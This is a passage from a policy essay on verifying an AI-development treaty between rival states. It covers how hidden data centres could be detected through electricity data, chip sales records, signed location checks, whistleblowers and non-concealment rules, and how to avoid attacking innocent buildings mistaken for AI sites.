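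The owner might put the chips underground or inside a factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed and notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether a rival could detect data centres there. A reactor like those that drive aircraft carriers could supply enough power if the site needed its own.

### Searching with power data

AI chips use a lot of electricity at a steady rate, day and night. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had such an even load, so a small AI site with its own meter would be easy to pick out.

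Utilities have already done something similar. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. At the peak there were roughly 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as those 16 chips. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters. The gaps showed where to look for theft, and thefts fell by more than 80 per cent.

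A more careful cheat would put the chips behind the meter of a large factory. Parshall assumes that the host must normally use at least five times as much power as the chips, and counts about 235,000 such places in the United States for groups of 16 chips. Inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. If *k* of *N* possible hosts hide chips, the probability that *n* random visits find none of them is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. Larger training runs are easier to catch because they need more hiding places.

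The table gives Parshall's central estimates of the visits needed each year to find at least one hidden group within two years. The estimates allow for small groups hidden in very large factories and assume that an inspector who visits the right place always finds the chips.

| Arithmetic operations in the run | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 33,142 | 39,966 | 52,943 |
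| 10²⁶ | 5,350 | 6,748 | 9,780 |
| 10²⁷ | 621 | 804 | 1,220 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency OSHA makes about 30,000 inspections a year. If each visit took two inspectors two days, the visits in the 95 per cent column would require about 15 full-time inspectors for the largest runs and about 120 for runs a tenth as large.

The staffing is cheap, but political approval would be much harder to get, because no American government is likely to let foreign officials into 800 randomly chosen factories a year. Parshall also assumes that nobody has falsified the power data, which is reasonable when a government is looking for a hidden company project. In a vulnerability agreement, the government itself may be hiding the site, and it can usually alter the utility's records. Power monitoring would therefore help A police its own companies more than it would help B catch A hiding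 a site.

### Sales records and chip location checks

B can also compare the number of chips A should have with the number it has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, but a large gap between purchases and declarations would give B good reason to ask questions.

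Smuggling makes these totals less reliable. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Chips that enter legally are also hard to track. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that once chips are in China, American controls depend on credible audits, and the United States has little leverage there. ChinaTalk's range for China's total computing power is so wide that several very large sites could go uncounted.

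New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if both states could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The AI Futures Project proposes such joint control and, according to Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the two sides could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project's *Additional research for Plan A* reports substantial uncertainty about covert projects, so the estimate is less precise than that figure suggests.

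A chip could also help confirm its location. In one design, a trusted computer sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a built-in secret key and sends it back. Signals can't travel faster than light, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. This could show that a chip was still in the right region, but not that it was in Larkfield.

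The check fails if A extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from another device. A could also disconnect the chip, though the missing response would be suspicious. Baker and colleagues warn that owners may have to replace chips that lack strong security features. Location checks therefore suit future purchases better than the chips A already owns, and they are more useful against smugglers than against a state with its own chip engineers.

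### Informants

Any of the people who build and run a hidden site might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say that how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Suppose 100 people understand what a hidden site is for, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is 63 per cent in the first year and 95 per cent over three years. If each person's chance is only 0.1 per cent, the chance of a report in the first year is about 10 per cent. A government that can threaten its employees' families will probably face a chance closer to the lower figure.

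Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, but B would need their names, which A most wants to withhold. Interviewing electricians and cooling engineers would be a sensible compromise, because they know how much equipment a building holds and usually can't access the weights. A whistleblower programme should accept reports about the locations and quantities of chips but refuse technical files, because accepting them would make it a channel for theft.

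### Letting the satellites see

Satellites work much better if the other side doesn't hide from them. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that before the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in 1972, researchers had worked intensively on ways to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The resulting agreement on missiles bans deliberate concealment, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty does, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*. Both make an exception for current construction practices, so a factory that had always assembled missiles under a roof could continue to do so.

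An AI agreement could apply the rule to the parts of a data centre that reveal its size. A would promise not to cover its cooling equipment or substations, disguise an AI hall as a warehouse, or put false sources of heat on a roof. A could still build ordinary walls and roofs, which would hide the racks and the guards. B would get much of what it needs without A having to open a building, and A would disclose almost nothing new to a thief.

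The exception for current practices needs more care than it did in 1972, because data centre designs change quickly. A could claim that its next cooling system was invisible from above only by coincidence. The agreement should list the features that must stay visible, and require a meter reading or a visit wherever a new design hides them. It also needs a rule on underground sites, which hide all of these features and are harder to bomb.

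The 1972 rule didn't prevent arguments. A declassified document in the Ford Library records four compliance issues that the United States raised in the joint commission, including concealment. A list of alleged Soviet violations held by the CIA also includes increased camouflage and falsified reports on retired missiles. These were one side's accusations, but they show that a ban on concealment needs a forum for settling disputes. Another document in the Ford Library shows that American negotiators had proposed one as early as the second week of talks.

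### Failures, signs and repairs

| Failure | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A omits a site | Unexplained cooling equipment, missing chips or an informant's report | Question A, then inspect, and penalise A if the site is real |
| The list is out of date | B sees a new hall or a falling meter reading before A reports it | A corrects the list within five days and explains the delay |
| A declares a decoy | Empty racks, old chips or serial numbers that appear twice | Random racks, and inspections of several sites on the same day |
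| A moves the weights | Usually no sign | Don't rely on their location |
| B uses inspectors as spies | Questions or detours unrelated to the declaration, or a hidden device | Expel the inspector, send a replacement and change the route |
| Somebody leaks the list | Outsiders have details that only the declaration contained | Trace the copy, tighten security at the sites and reduce the number of copies |

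A state that omits a site from its declaration should face a real penalty. Parshall, using a standard result from inspection theory, says that a rational state cheats if its chance of being caught is below *gain* / (*gain* + *penalty*). If A's only punishment for hiding a site is having to declare it, the penalty is close to zero and even a very high chance of detection won't deter cheating. If the penalty equals the gain, a 50 per cent chance is enough. Possible penalties include losing the right to seal any sites for five years or having to accept extra inspections.

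Penalties of this kind also let the agreement survive a violation. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, yet the treaty survived and the Soviet and American governments later negotiated new ones. Governments would have less time to repair a vulnerability agreement, because a violator might finish a dangerous model at a hidden site within months.

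Smugglers of Nvidia chips have already used decoys, according to an investigation by the news site The Information that Gregory Allen cites in written testimony to a US House committee. The site reported that when smugglers learned of a coming inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. An inspector at Larkfield should therefore check that a chip works and is the right type, as well as reading its label. Visiting several sites on the same day would stop A from showing the same chips twice.

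Early warning creates a similar opportunity. Under the chemical weapons timetable, a host can learn which site will be inspected a day or more before it has to start recording departing vehicles. A could use that time to remove some racks, though it would struggle to remove a large hall's cooling and power equipment. The chemical rules also exempt people and private cars leaving the site from searches. An AI agreement could let inspectors check any vehicle big enough to hold a server, but searching for model weights would be pointless, since A could have sent them over a network before the inspectors landed.

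Spying can be hard to distinguish from thorough inspection. The United States placed CIA staff in inspection teams in Iraq, so a host has good reason to be wary. But a host could also avoid awkward questions by calling them espionage. Agreeing on a fixed list of permitted measurements before the first visit would make the difference clearer. To trace a leak, A could word each official copy of its declaration slightly differently without changing the facts.

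### When an innocent site looks like a hidden one

The worst result of this search would be an attack on a building unrelated to frontier AI. Many buildings share the features B is looking for. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 American cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10 gigawatts. Telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also use power steadily all day.

Suppose A has 300 large buildings that resemble data centres, and two of them are hidden AI sites. B's analysts correctly flag 90 per cent of hidden sites and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other buildings. On average they flag about 17 buildings, of which fewer than two are hidden sites. If B attacked every flagged building, it would destroy about eight other buildings for every hidden site.

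If a second test with the same error rates also flagged a building, the chance that it was an undeclared AI site would rise from about 11 to 68 per cent, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. Errors in heat and power data are related, because a cryptocurrency mine looks suspicious in both. An inspector in the doorway could probably tell at once that the mine's machines were not AI servers.

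American analysts faced a similar problem after 1972, when the Soviet Union built launch control facilities that resembled missile silos. The United States raised the issue in the joint commission, where the Soviet side could offer an explanation. The talks didn't convince everyone, and the list of alleged violations held by the CIA still includes silos whose design was "too similar" to a launch silo's.

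The agreement should therefore set out what happens before anyone treats a building as a target. As with a sealed site, B asks about it and A has five days to answer. If the answer doesn't satisfy B, inspectors go in under the chemical weapons timetable, which allows about another five days. Ten days is roughly 5 per cent of a six-month training run, a short delay to accept to avoid a mistaken attack. If only a month of training is left, ten days is a third of the remaining time, and B may not be willing to wait. For such cases the agreement could require A to let an inspector reach the doorway within 48 hours, and leave the rest of the visit for later.

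If A refuses an inspection, B will assume that A is hiding something forbidden. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do. A refusal would then justify penalties but, as with Iraq, it wouldn't prove that B's assumption was right.

A can reduce the number of alarms by identifying its large cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres before B asks about them. These buildings hold no frontier weights, so telling B what they are gives a model thief almost nothing.
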